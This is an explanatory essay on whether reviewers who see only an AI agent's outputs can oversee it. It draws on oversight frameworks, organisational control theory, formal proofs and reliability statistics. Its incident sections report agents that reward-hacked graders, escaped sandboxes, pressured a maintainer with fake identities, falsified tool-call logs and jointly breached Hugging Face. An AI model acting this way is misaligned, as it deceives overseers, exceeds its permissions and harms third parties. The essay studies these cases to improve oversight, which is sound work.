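# Can reviewers who see only outputs oversee AI agents?

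## AI agents, their outputs and the people who review them

Human oversight of AI agents means people supervising AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a database. Asked about a refund, a chatbot explains the refund rules, while an agent looks up the order, applies the rules and moves the money. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a shift from systems that answer to systems that act. Developers already use agents to alter software, analyse data and deal with customers. The person responsible for the task may see little of the work except the output, which is whatever the agent hands over at the end, such as an answer, a document, a code change or a completed transaction. They then have to accept it or send it back.

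### One task from request to output

Suppose a company sells software by monthly subscription, and customers who switch to a more expensive plan mid-month see two charges on their cards. An engineer on the billing team asks an agent to find the cause and fix it. The agent has access to the company's code, automated tests, customer database and payment processor account. The engineer will also decide whether the fix goes live.

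A language model cannot open a file by itself. It needs a harness, which Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results. The harness passes the request to the model, which writes a plan or a command. The harness runs the command and feeds back the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops issuing commands.

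In the billing case, the agent plans to reproduce the double charge, find the code responsible, correct it and run the tests. It reads the upgrade routine and searches the database for customers with two charges in one month. It finds that the routine issues an invoice for the new plan without cancelling the renewal invoice for the old one. The agent edits the routine and runs the tests. One test fails, so it edits the routine again, and the tests pass. The output is a change of about thirty lines, with a message that mid-month upgrades no longer cause a second charge. The trace is the record of everything between the request and that output, including plans, tool calls, their results and any written reasoning. Here it might run to four hundred entries.

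Anthropic also distinguishes the agent's closing message from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment the agent worked in. An agent may end by writing "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. For the billing agent, the outcome is what the payment system charges the next customer who upgrades.

That run went well, but two bad runs could end with the same confident message. In one, the agent stops the double charge by making the system discard any second invoice to a customer within a month. This also blocks proper charges to customers who upgrade and buy an add-on in that time. Every test passes because none includes such a customer. In the other, the thirty lines are correct, but the agent reproduced the fault by upgrading two real customers' accounts, charging their cards and refunding them. It also uploaded the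 whole customer table, including names and addresses, to an outside data-analysis service.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a test collection of faults like the discarded invoice, built from real software projects. The researchers inserted 500 changes, each of which altered a behaviour described in the project's documentation but still passed the existing tests. The collection shows that a passing test suite can hide such changes, but because the researchers planted them, it doesn't measure how often agents make them unprompted.

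### Where a person can look or step in

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, lists seven positions a person can take: set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, monitor the work, intervene in it, inspect the result or investigate an incident. Each gives the person different information. They reduce to the following for the billing fix.

| Moment | What the engineer sees | What stays out of sight | What the engineer can still change |
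|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | The request, the agent's permissions, perhaps a plan | Every actual command and edit | The goal, the limits, whether to start at all |
| At an approval prompt | One proposed action, such as a database query | How it combines with the steps around it | That action |
| During the work | A stream of tool calls and results | The steps still to come, and whatever scrolls past unread | The remaining steps, given a working way to stop |
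| After it, from the output | Thirty changed lines and a message | The test charges and the upload | Whether the change goes live |
| After it, from the trace | Every recorded step | Anything the log failed to record | Whether the change goes live, and some repairs |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets its user choose when to review its work. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, plan mode lets the agent explore and write a proposal, and normally blocks edits until the user approves it. In manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Another setting accepts file edits automatically and leaves the user to review them afterwards. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those that go beyond the request. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto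 mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise, so an engineer who keeps the default settings will see few prompts and do most of the reviewing at the end. Anthropic cautions that auto mode does not replace review of sensitive operations, which surely include those on a live billing system.

Reviewing earlier or more often also has drawbacks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a person who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong value in a later command, and a person who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. A person who is asked only after an irreversible step has been notified but has no control over that step. Baum and colleagues add that reviewing each action defeats the purpose of delegating, while reviewing broad patterns catches some harms only after they have happened. Their example is an agent that handles dozens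 of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour.

They propose doing much of the oversight before the run. The person in charge writes rules, limits and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, then revises them after inspecting the logs. For the billing agent, the rules might forbid charges to real accounts and require approval for any upload. They make a philosophical argument and report no trial. The proposal also depends on somebody thinking of uploads in advance and somebody reading the logs.

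### Sign-off and real review

In output-only review, a person accepts or rejects an agent's output without seeing the trace or watching the system work. Process-level access lets a reviewer see how the agent did the work, or is doing it, through traces, logs, live observation or on-site inspection. Both terms describe what a reviewer can see, not what the reviewer does with it. A sign-off is a recorded approval, whether or not anyone examined the work first. A real review is an examination that could have found a fault and changed the outcome.

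A reviewer doesn't always need to see an agent's process to do a real review, and seeing it doesn't guarantee one. An engineer who has only the thirty lines can run them on an invented customer who upgrades and buys an add-on in the same month, notice the missing charge and refuse the change. An engineer with the full trace may scroll to the bottom, see that the tests passed and click approve. Whether a review is real also depends on the fault. Testing with invented customers exposes the discarded invoice but would never expose the upload.

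### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what a person needs to oversee an AI system well. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They reason that a person can reliably reduce a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and the person can perform that action (self-control), knows of the risk and the remedy (epistemic access), and wants to act (fitting intentions).

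Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The billing engineer has it over the code as long as nothing goes live without approval. If the company's release system publishes every change after an hour regardless of objections, the reject button is what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that does not work. A reviewer can also lose causal power over an effect once it has happened. Rejecting the code does not retrieve a customer table that has already left the company. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work against agents whose actions are irreversible.

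Epistemic access means having sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the situation in which a person has to decide, including what could go wrong and which intervention would help. An engineer who knows the billing rules may learn enough from thirty lines of code to judge the invoices, but will learn nothing about the upload from those lines.

Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through on it. Sterz and colleagues mention severe lack of sleep, and work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, as things that can undermine it. The billing engineer might lack it when reviewing the fortieth agent-written change of the day after a night on call. Fitting intentions are the will to do the job properly. They weaken when roles conflict. For example, an engineer whose manager wants the billing complaint closed before the month-end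 invoices go out has a reason not to look closely.

The design of the job affects both. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which subject experts checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had twenty minutes for 82 answers, or about fifteen seconds each. They often went through the tests one by one, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The workshops recorded people's experiences and needs, so we can't tell from them how many grading errors participants missed, but the frustration matters for a task that someone must repeat every week.

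A reviewer can meet one condition and fail another. An operator who watches the billing agent's log live may see the upload begin but have no permission to cut off the agent's access, and so have epistemic access without causal power. The engineer at the end has full power to refuse the change but doesn't know that anything was uploaded. A third colleague might have the trace and the permissions, and be well rested, but still approve the change because the complaint is overdue.

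Sterz and colleagues also argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, the engineer who had no means of learning about the upload was not morally responsible for preventing it, even though the engineer's name is on the approval. Baum, who also worked on that paper, and colleagues argue that the person who sets an agent to work must answer for what follows regardless of fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. The engineer in the billing case had both roles, and on these accounts is blameless as the reviewer but answerable as the person who gave the agent its task and permissions.

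The conditions can be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough in a given setting. They also wrote about AI systems in general, such as hiring tools or factory robots.

### The Dagstuhl framework

A later group, which met in 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, turned these conditions into a scheme for organisations to fill in. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Under this definition, an engineer who sees only the thirty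 lines is monitoring the system's output but not its operation.

The framework has a task layer, which contains the job, the AI system, its users and the organisation's rules, and an oversight layer, which contains the overseers with their tools, time and authority. The layers describe roles, so one engineer can be in both. The oversight layer has three parts. In real-time oversight, people would block this billing change. In systemic oversight, they would notice over several months that the agent's fixes tend to lose invoices, and would change its set-up. In compliance oversight, they would enforce the company's data-protection duties, which the upload may have breached. People in each layer follow the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening.

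The framework's three requirements for monitoring are its most useful part for judging a reviewer's position. The information must be available, and the overseer must notice the relevant cue and interpret it correctly. An engineer who sees only the output has no information about the upload. With the trace, the engineer can find the upload at entry 212 of 400, but may scroll past it or may notice it and assume that the outside service is an approved supplier. Access to the trace therefore meets only the first requirement. The framework's criteria for intervention are whether the overseer is able to act, which covers authority, skill and willingness, and whether a suitable intervention exists at that moment.

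Gaube and colleagues tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to find that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people spot gaps on paper, but they did not measure whether organisations that use it suffer fewer harms. They accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI systems interact, and warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

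### Two questions for a reviewer of outputs

Can a reviewer who sees only outputs judge whether the result is right? Can they also judge whether the agent acted acceptably while producing it? The discarded invoice is an example of the first question, and the upload is an example of the second.

Papers disagree about how well reviewers can judge agents' results. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone, because AI systems err at rates and in patterns that such review does not detect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* gives some support for a more favourable view for some tasks. Where the state of the world is structured, as with database fields, test results and transaction receipts, checks can provide evidence that is independent of the agent's own account. Goals such as making a document accurate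 are harder to check this way. The billing fix is fairly easy to check because anyone can compare a charge with a price list, though the value of that check depends largely on whether someone compares the right charges.

An agent's conduct is harder to judge from its output. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Shang et al., 2026), a study of developers who use software agents, discusses reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the measure of success in a way that defeats its purpose. Because the output may be right for the wrong reasons, the study concludes that users also need to review how the agent produced it. Anthropic's sample test for a customer-service agent likewise checks the result and the conduct separately. One check is whether the system shows a processed refund. Another uses the agent's tool calls to determine whether it verified the customer's identity and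 kept the refund to 100 or less. The refund record would look the same if the agent had skipped the identity check.

Even a reviewer who sees every step may not be able to tell what counts as acceptable. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy during a simulated flight-booking task. The run failed the test as written, but Anthropic judged the solution better for the user. An airline might object to the loophole. The billing engineer who finds the upload in the trace has the same difficulty if the company never wrote down which outside services an agent may use.

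## When checking the finished result is enough

### Teams that no longer read the code

Some software teams now judge the code their agents write by running it instead of reading it. StrongDM, a security software company, set up such a team in July 2025. Its co-founder Justin McCarthy (2026) describes the method in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. People on the team are not allowed to write or review code.

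At first the team had no good substitute for reading the code. Its agents took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returned "true" because that was enough to pass a narrow test. An agent could also rewrite a test stored with the code so that the code passed. The team therefore wrote scenarios, descriptions of something a user would do from start to finish, and kept many of them outside the codebase, where the agents could not see them. A language model judges the runs, and the team asks what fraction would probably satisfy the user. The team also built copies of outside services such as Slack and Google Docs. It can run thousands of scenarios an hour against these copies, including failures that would be dangerous to provoke in the real services.

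One argument for checking only the finished result is that customers use the software and never see the source code. A team that reads every line can work only as fast as its readers, while scenarios run at machine speed. A reviewer who follows each step may also start correcting the agent's methods when only the result matters. McCarthy adds that in late 2024, long coding runs by the best models began to build on correct work instead of accumulating errors. StrongDM describes its approach as validation replacing code review.

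The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who saw a demonstration, wrote that significant numbers of experienced developers were adopting the ban on hand-written code by January 2026. He was less sure about the ban on review, and asked how it could be sensible when language models make mistakes no human would make. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that the method inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not prepared for it. McCarthy's account shows that a team can work this way, but it gives no defect rates and no comparison with human-reviewed code, so the reliability of the software remains unknown.

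### When managers and regulators can rely on results

Managers faced the same choice long before AI agents. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes the parts distribution division of a large company. The division's purchasing department had 22 employees and bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The warehouse that stored and shipped the items employed about 1,400 people, including about 150 managers.

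Ouchi explains the gap by what each department had to check. A purchasing agent asked three or four manufacturers for prices and chose among them based on price and reliability. The agent did not have to find out whether a supplier ran its factory well, because the competing bids showed what a fair price was. The purchasing supervisor could check agents' decisions against cost without watching how they made them. A warehouse foreman had no comparable measure and spent the day watching people work.

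Even so, the purchasing supervisor reminded every agent never to accept gifts from suppliers. The rule was needed because a gift might not show in the price of a part, so a check on results could miss it.

Ouchi generalises from such cases with two questions. Can the manager measure the result? Does the manager understand how the work produces it?

| | The manager understands how the work produces the result | The manager does not |
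|---|---|---|
| The manager can measure the result | Watch the work or measure the result (Apollo moon programme) | Measure the result (fashion boutique) |
| The manager cannot measure it well | Watch the work (tin-can plant) | Choose and train committed people (research laboratory) |

The boutique example is the best argument for output review. Nobody can write down the rules that make a good fashion buyer, so the owner would learn little from watching one at work. But the owner can measure each buyer's sales, profit margins and markdowns on unsold dresses. Some agent work is similar. An engineer may be unable to tell from an agent's trace whether an unusual approach to a bug is clever or foolish, but can check whether the bug is gone.

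The result of an Apollo mission was clear, since the capsule either got to the moon and back or it didn't. Ouchi still expects close control of the work, with hundreds of ground controllers monitoring every step, because a single failure would be disastrous and checking the result afterward could not prevent it.

Ouchi also argues that an organisation can tolerate people whose goals differ widely from its own only if it can evaluate their performance precisely. When performance is hard to judge, it needs people who already share its aims. Similarly, the less sure a supervisor is that an agent is pursuing the task as intended, the more exact the check on its results has to be. One of his arguments against close monitoring is that it offends people's sense of autonomy and leaves them merely compliant. This presumably matters much less for software, but close monitoring still takes supervisors'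 time.

Managers may also measure results for reasons unrelated to whether the measure is good enough. Ouchi and Maguire (1975), in *Organizational Control: Two Functions*, studied employees across five levels of hierarchy and found that managers used output measures when they needed legitimate evidence of performance. Watching behaviour and measuring output were independent and did not substitute for each other. A dashboard of passing tests could meet the same need for evidence, whatever the tests covered.

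Regulators have another reason to set rules about results rather than methods. A rule can limit workers' exposure to a chemical and let each firm find the cheapest way to comply, or it can prescribe the equipment. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) point out in *Management-Based Regulation* that prescribing equipment can remove a firm's incentive to look for something better. An agent could likewise lose its incentive to look for a better method if its supervisor insists on a familiar sequence of steps.

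But they think performance rules are probably appropriate only where the regulator can cheaply measure the output and evaluate its effect on society. A proxy will do if it tracks the output closely. For example, a regulator can estimate a plant's carbon dioxide emissions from its inputs, without installing detectors.

Checking the finished product is not enough in meat processing. Inspectors cannot see or smell microbes, laboratory results take time, and firms must sometimes ship perishable meat before the results arrive. Contamination also varies within a single lot, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the rest is clean. Safety is even harder to check at chemical plants. No laboratory test shows that a plant handles its chemicals safely, and accidents are so rare that a year without one is weak evidence of safety. For such problems, Coglianese and Lazer favour requiring firms to plan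 for hazards and document what they do.

### Four conditions for agents

Carried over to AI agents, these arguments yield four conditions under which a reviewer can rely on the output alone:

- The output contains every effect that matters. Nothing important happened along the way that the reviewer cannot see in what the agent handed over.
- The check is sound. A result that does not meet the criterion will not pass.
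- The criterion is complete. A result that meets it is one the user would accept on reflection.
- The reviewer can reject a bad result before it does harm.

Soundness and completeness are easy to confuse. Suppose the criterion for a billing system is that every customer pays the listed price. Checking only ten of ten thousand customers is unsound, because a system that overcharges other customers could pass. Checking all ten thousand is sound, but the criterion may still be incomplete because it leaves out something the company cares about, such as correct tax records.

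When all four conditions hold, the trace adds nothing to the decision to accept or refuse the result, though it may still help someone work out why a bad result happened. If any condition fails, meeting the others more fully does not make up for it.

### Mathematical proofs

A mathematical proof that a computer can check comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs and the statements they prove. Someone first writes the theorem as a formal statement, and Lean accepts a proof of it only if every step follows Lean's rules. A person can run the check without following the argument or knowing how many failed attempts came before it.

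If the model that wrote a Lean proof could do nothing except write, reviewers who see its output see every effect that matters. Lean's check of the proof is sound unless Lean has a fault. A wrong proof does little harm as long as people run the check before relying on the proof.

The criterion is the weak point, because Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, and a person has to judge whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. A theorem about every even prime number greater than two is true whatever its conclusion, because there are no such numbers. A mistake in a definition can make a serious theorem vacuous in the same way, and Lean would still accept the proof. Lean still saves the reviewer a lot of work, because reading the statement and its definitions is usually far easier than reading the proof.

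OpenAI's 2026 releases show why formal checks matter. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced ten results, and the model that found them also wrote a Lean version of each argument. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, after posing roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, only some had Lean versions, and OpenAI acknowledged that results without one could contain issues.

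Less than a day later, the company withdrew three of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. Lean would not accept a proof that depended on such a step. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Errors in statements and hypotheses matter even for results with a valid Lean proof, because the written theorem can be stronger than the one formally proved.

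Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2 per cent, were corrected or withdrawn, but that is not the error rate. The count reflects about a day of corrections, and Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, relaying Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said about half the results were released without full verification.

Human readers have to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI wrote about an earlier set of research-level problems that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Experts are scarce, and a model can write papers faster than they can read them. Checking is then no longer easy, which makes the main argument for looking only at the output much weaker.

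Correctness may not be the only criterion either. Mint reports that mathematicians have questioned whether the AI-generated solutions are clear enough for others to understand and build on. A Lean check shows whether a theorem follows, but not whether anyone has learned a technique from it. An engineer who only needs a formula to be true can ignore this, but a mathematician working in the field may not be able to.

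### The billing fix

The billing agent's thirty-line change only partly meets the conditions. The company can reject the code before it causes wrong invoices, but by then the card charges and the upload have already happened, and neither appears in the code.

The existing tests are not a reliable check, since they passed the version that discarded legitimate invoices. StrongDM's method would help if the company turned the invented customer who upgrades and buys an add-on into a scenario that the agent cannot edit. Like any test, the scenario would not cover combinations of purchases that nobody thought to include. Reading the code might not catch errors in those cases either, because programmers also miss defects in code that has passed its checks.

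The criterion is also incomplete. The company needs to charge customers what they owe, but it also needs correct tax records and code that the next engineer can maintain. It could add checks for some of this, but maintainability is partly a matter of judgement, so somebody probably has to read the code.

The company can bring the task closer to the four conditions before the agent starts. If the agent works against a copy of the payment processor, it can reproduce the double charge without charging a real card. If its working environment holds only invented customers and cannot reach outside services, it cannot upload the customer table. The thirty lines would then contain nearly everything the agent did that matters, and the engineer would need the trace much less to judge them. This takes work and depends on the restrictions holding. It also makes the agent somewhat less useful, because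 it cannot investigate faults that appear only in the live system.

### A maintainer who refused a change

A person judging a submission from outside can sometimes stop an agent that is trying to do harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed such a case in 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge given to agents from several developers. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's model Mythos 5.

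In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created false identities to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which outside contributions to accept, to approve it. The maintainer refused, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also reports, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The maintainer could catch the danger without the agent's trace because it was in the submitted change itself, and the project's approval step kept the code out until someone had looked at it. Two of the four conditions therefore held, at least for this danger. However, the check was one person's judgement, which the agent was trying to influence. AISI cautions that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". A single refusal shows that such a review can work but not how often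 it would, and a more tired or trusting maintainer might have approved the change.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the runs do not show how often released products behave this way.

Refusing the code did not address the agents' other conduct. Agents in the same evaluation sent messages to real people and left public offers to collaborate with other agents, and none of this was part of the change the maintainer reviewed. AISI learned of the problem when its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and its staff then reconstructed what had happened from the transcripts.

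## What a finished result does not show

An agent's output can leave out four things. The agent may have caused side effects, which are changes to anything other than what it hands over, such as the messages to strangers in AISI's evaluation. It may have used forbidden means, reaching a correct result in a way the user had ruled out. It may have relied on an assumption that nobody tested. It may also have had a near miss, an attempt that would have done harm if it had worked, which usually leaves no mark on the output because it failed.

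### A correct average taken from one fly

In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), Passi and Singh report fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there give agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex ordinary lab tasks, then examine the outputs, traces and logs to decide whether a scientist would accept the agents' methods.

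In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. Tracking software had already estimated each fly's forward speed in every video frame. The team expected the agent to average each fly's speed in each condition, then average those results across the flies.

The numbers in the agent's output file fell within the tolerance the team had set, so the run passed. When the team reviewed the run, they found that the agent had copied the record of one fly, which had a lot of labelled data, to stand in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. Ryo, the project's lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

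The agent assumed that one fly was typical and never tested this. On the next set of videos, the fly with the most labels might be unusually fast. Even on this set, a paper reporting the figure would imply that the researchers had averaged all the flies. The shortcut also threw away the variation between flies, which a biologist needs in order to judge whether the light had any effect.

A better check on the output could have caught this. The team could have required the file to include each fly's averages, or run the agent on invented data in which the best-labelled fly was an outlier. But somebody has to suspect a shortcut before writing a check for it, and the team learned of this one by reading the record of the run.

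Ryo also described an error that is harder to see. In another task, the agent has to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg is on the ground or swinging through the air. The labels only make sense while the fly is walking, so the agent has to line up the leg data with a second file that lists the walking frames. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one frame.

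When every label is a frame late, the code still runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible. Ryo's quick visual test is to check that a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, but they can still alternate despite the shift. Comparing the labels with handmade ones might reveal it, but only around the moments when a leg lifts or lands, because elsewhere the neighbouring frame has the same label.

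Passi and Singh studied one laboratory closely and chose cases that illustrate their argument. They don't report how often agents make such errors. But the fly case shows that a run can pass a numerical check that scientists carefully designed and still use a method they would reject.

### Forbidden means that earned a reward

Nobody had told the agent not to rely on a single fly, but agents also reach correct results in ways that their instructions or set-up rule out. OpenAI found several examples when it reviewed the training of the model behind a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets.

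In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without direct access to the original. It could send test inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. Instead, it found a way to reach the original and copied it into its submission. The copy was exact, so the automated grader rewarded it. Because training reinforces whatever earns a reward, checking only the result made this behaviour more likely.

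Another agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time on a practice social media site. The site's interface had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine it was working on and changed the time that way. It also received a reward. A reviewer looking at the post would have seen the right time.

OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased over one training run. It also reports that the vast majority of the cheating it found involved looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history, and that users sometimes want an agent to find hidden shortcuts. The billing engineer, for example, might be delighted if the agent found last year's fix for the same double charge in the company's code history. A rule against looking things up would forbid some useful work along with the cheating, and the output alone often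 won't show which one the agent did.

### An outage and some early warnings

OpenAI runs agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments isolated from the rest of its systems and from the internet. To let agents install software, it gave them access to an internal server that stores software packages. Late on 4 July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation sent this server so much traffic that it stopped working. The agents' answers would not have revealed the outage. The outage itself alerted people, and investigators discovered only afterwards that agents had created an unauthorised account on the server and installed their own commands there.

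On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent tried to get online through the package server and failed. A reviewer who saw only the spreadsheet would have had no reason to suspect the attempt. By 26 May, other agents had got online by a similar route, and an internal team had observed some disallowed internet access.

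On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual activity. Responders traced it to evaluation agents that were using the package server to pass messages to each other, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have triggered an earlier response. The signs were in logs and security alerts, so people who reviewed only the agents' answers had even less chance of responding.

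### The scores and the messages at Hugging Face

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. One of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. Each gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to obtain a secret string called a flag. The instructions forbid other ways of getting the flag. OpenAI ran at least tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. It switched off its usual safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. For 198 of the tasks, no model has ever produced a correct answer, and ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

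Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. As the investigators understand it, OpenAI's scorer did not read the agents' transcripts, so agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags.

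Someone reading only the scores would then have concluded that the model was extraordinarily good at hacking. The only clue to the contrary would have been correct flags for some of the 198 unsolved tasks. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. But a model that had really improved that much would also start to solve those tasks, and OpenAI was running the evaluation to find out how good its models were.

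The agents did not take this easy route because they had wrongly concluded, from a paper describing ExploitGym, that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify a flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent days looking for ways to make a cheat look legitimate. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably because an outside process shut them down, and they probably never submitted an answer. In those cases, a reviewer who saw only outputs would have had nothing to review, although the harm had already happened.

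The messages and logs showed something very different. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they improvised a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, obtaining credentials and some internal data and downloading four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. On 20 July, after a security alert the day before and after comparing stolen credentials with Hugging Face, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

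Investigators also needed the transcripts to work out why the agents had done it. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. An AI model classified 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, with most in both groups. These figures are rough because the investigators did not have time to check the model's classifications carefully. The difference still matters for preventing a repeat, because storing the solutions more securely would remove only one of the two reasons to break in.

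Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, but nearly all carried on. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of those agents did. As small tests, agents had also falsified some tool-call records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Logs can therefore be wrong, although these tests were easy to spot.

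The setting was unusual, with impossible tasks, very long runs and reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its Codex product could cut the agents' tendency to attack out-of-scope systems to less than 1 per cent of the original level. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would attack such systems, but it is better evidence about scoring, because a scorer that compares only flags would miss these attacks in any setting.

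### How much 300 clean results prove

There is a statistical limit to how much checking many outputs can make up for what a single output leaves out, even when every check is perfect.

If an agent fails each task independently with probability *p*, its chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After such a run, the conventional 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

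| Outputs checked, with no failure | The failure rate could still be as high as | Time needed at five minutes per output |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | about 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 300,000 | about 0.001%, or one in 100,000 | 25,000 hours, about 12 years of full-time work |

One failure in 300 outputs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. The reviewer would need about 474 outputs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 1 per cent.

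The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the bound doubles, so 300 apparently clean outputs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 2 per cent. More generally, the bound is 3/(*nd*), where *d* is the chance of noticing a failure. If the output contains no sign of the failure, *d* is zero and there is no bound. The billing engineer could approve 300,000 correct code changes without learning anything about how often the agent uploads customer data.

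Engineers reached the limits of testing long ago with software that people's lives depend on. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) analysed black-box testing, in which testers feed a program inputs and check its outputs without using knowledge of its internal design. They considered programs whose chance of failure had to be between one in ten million and one in a billion over missions of one to ten hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the chance of failure is at most one in a billion over a ten-hour mission takes three billion missions without a failure, or 30 billion hours. Ten thousand computers running in parallel would need more than 300 years.

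Butler and Finelli also examined two possible ways around this. One is to use reliability growth models, which predict future failures from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. They found that these models still need far too much testing. The other is to have several teams write the same program separately and let the versions vote, on the assumption that they won't fail together. But showing that the versions fail independently at such low rates would take the same impossible amount of testing.

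The requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours also prompted Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), which examines what a clean record lets someone predict. If testers begin with no information about the failure rate and the program runs for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *s* hours without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). A year without failure therefore gives only even odds of another. Testers usually know something about how developers built a program, and that can justify more confidence. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with tests helped but still did not reach the levels required. Aviation's software rules call for both kinds of evidence.

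Most agents don't need to be nearly this reliable. If billing errors are easy to reverse, a company may be content to know that fewer than 1 per cent of fixes are wrong, and 300 clean outputs would be enough. A more common problem is that agents don't fit the assumptions behind the calculation.

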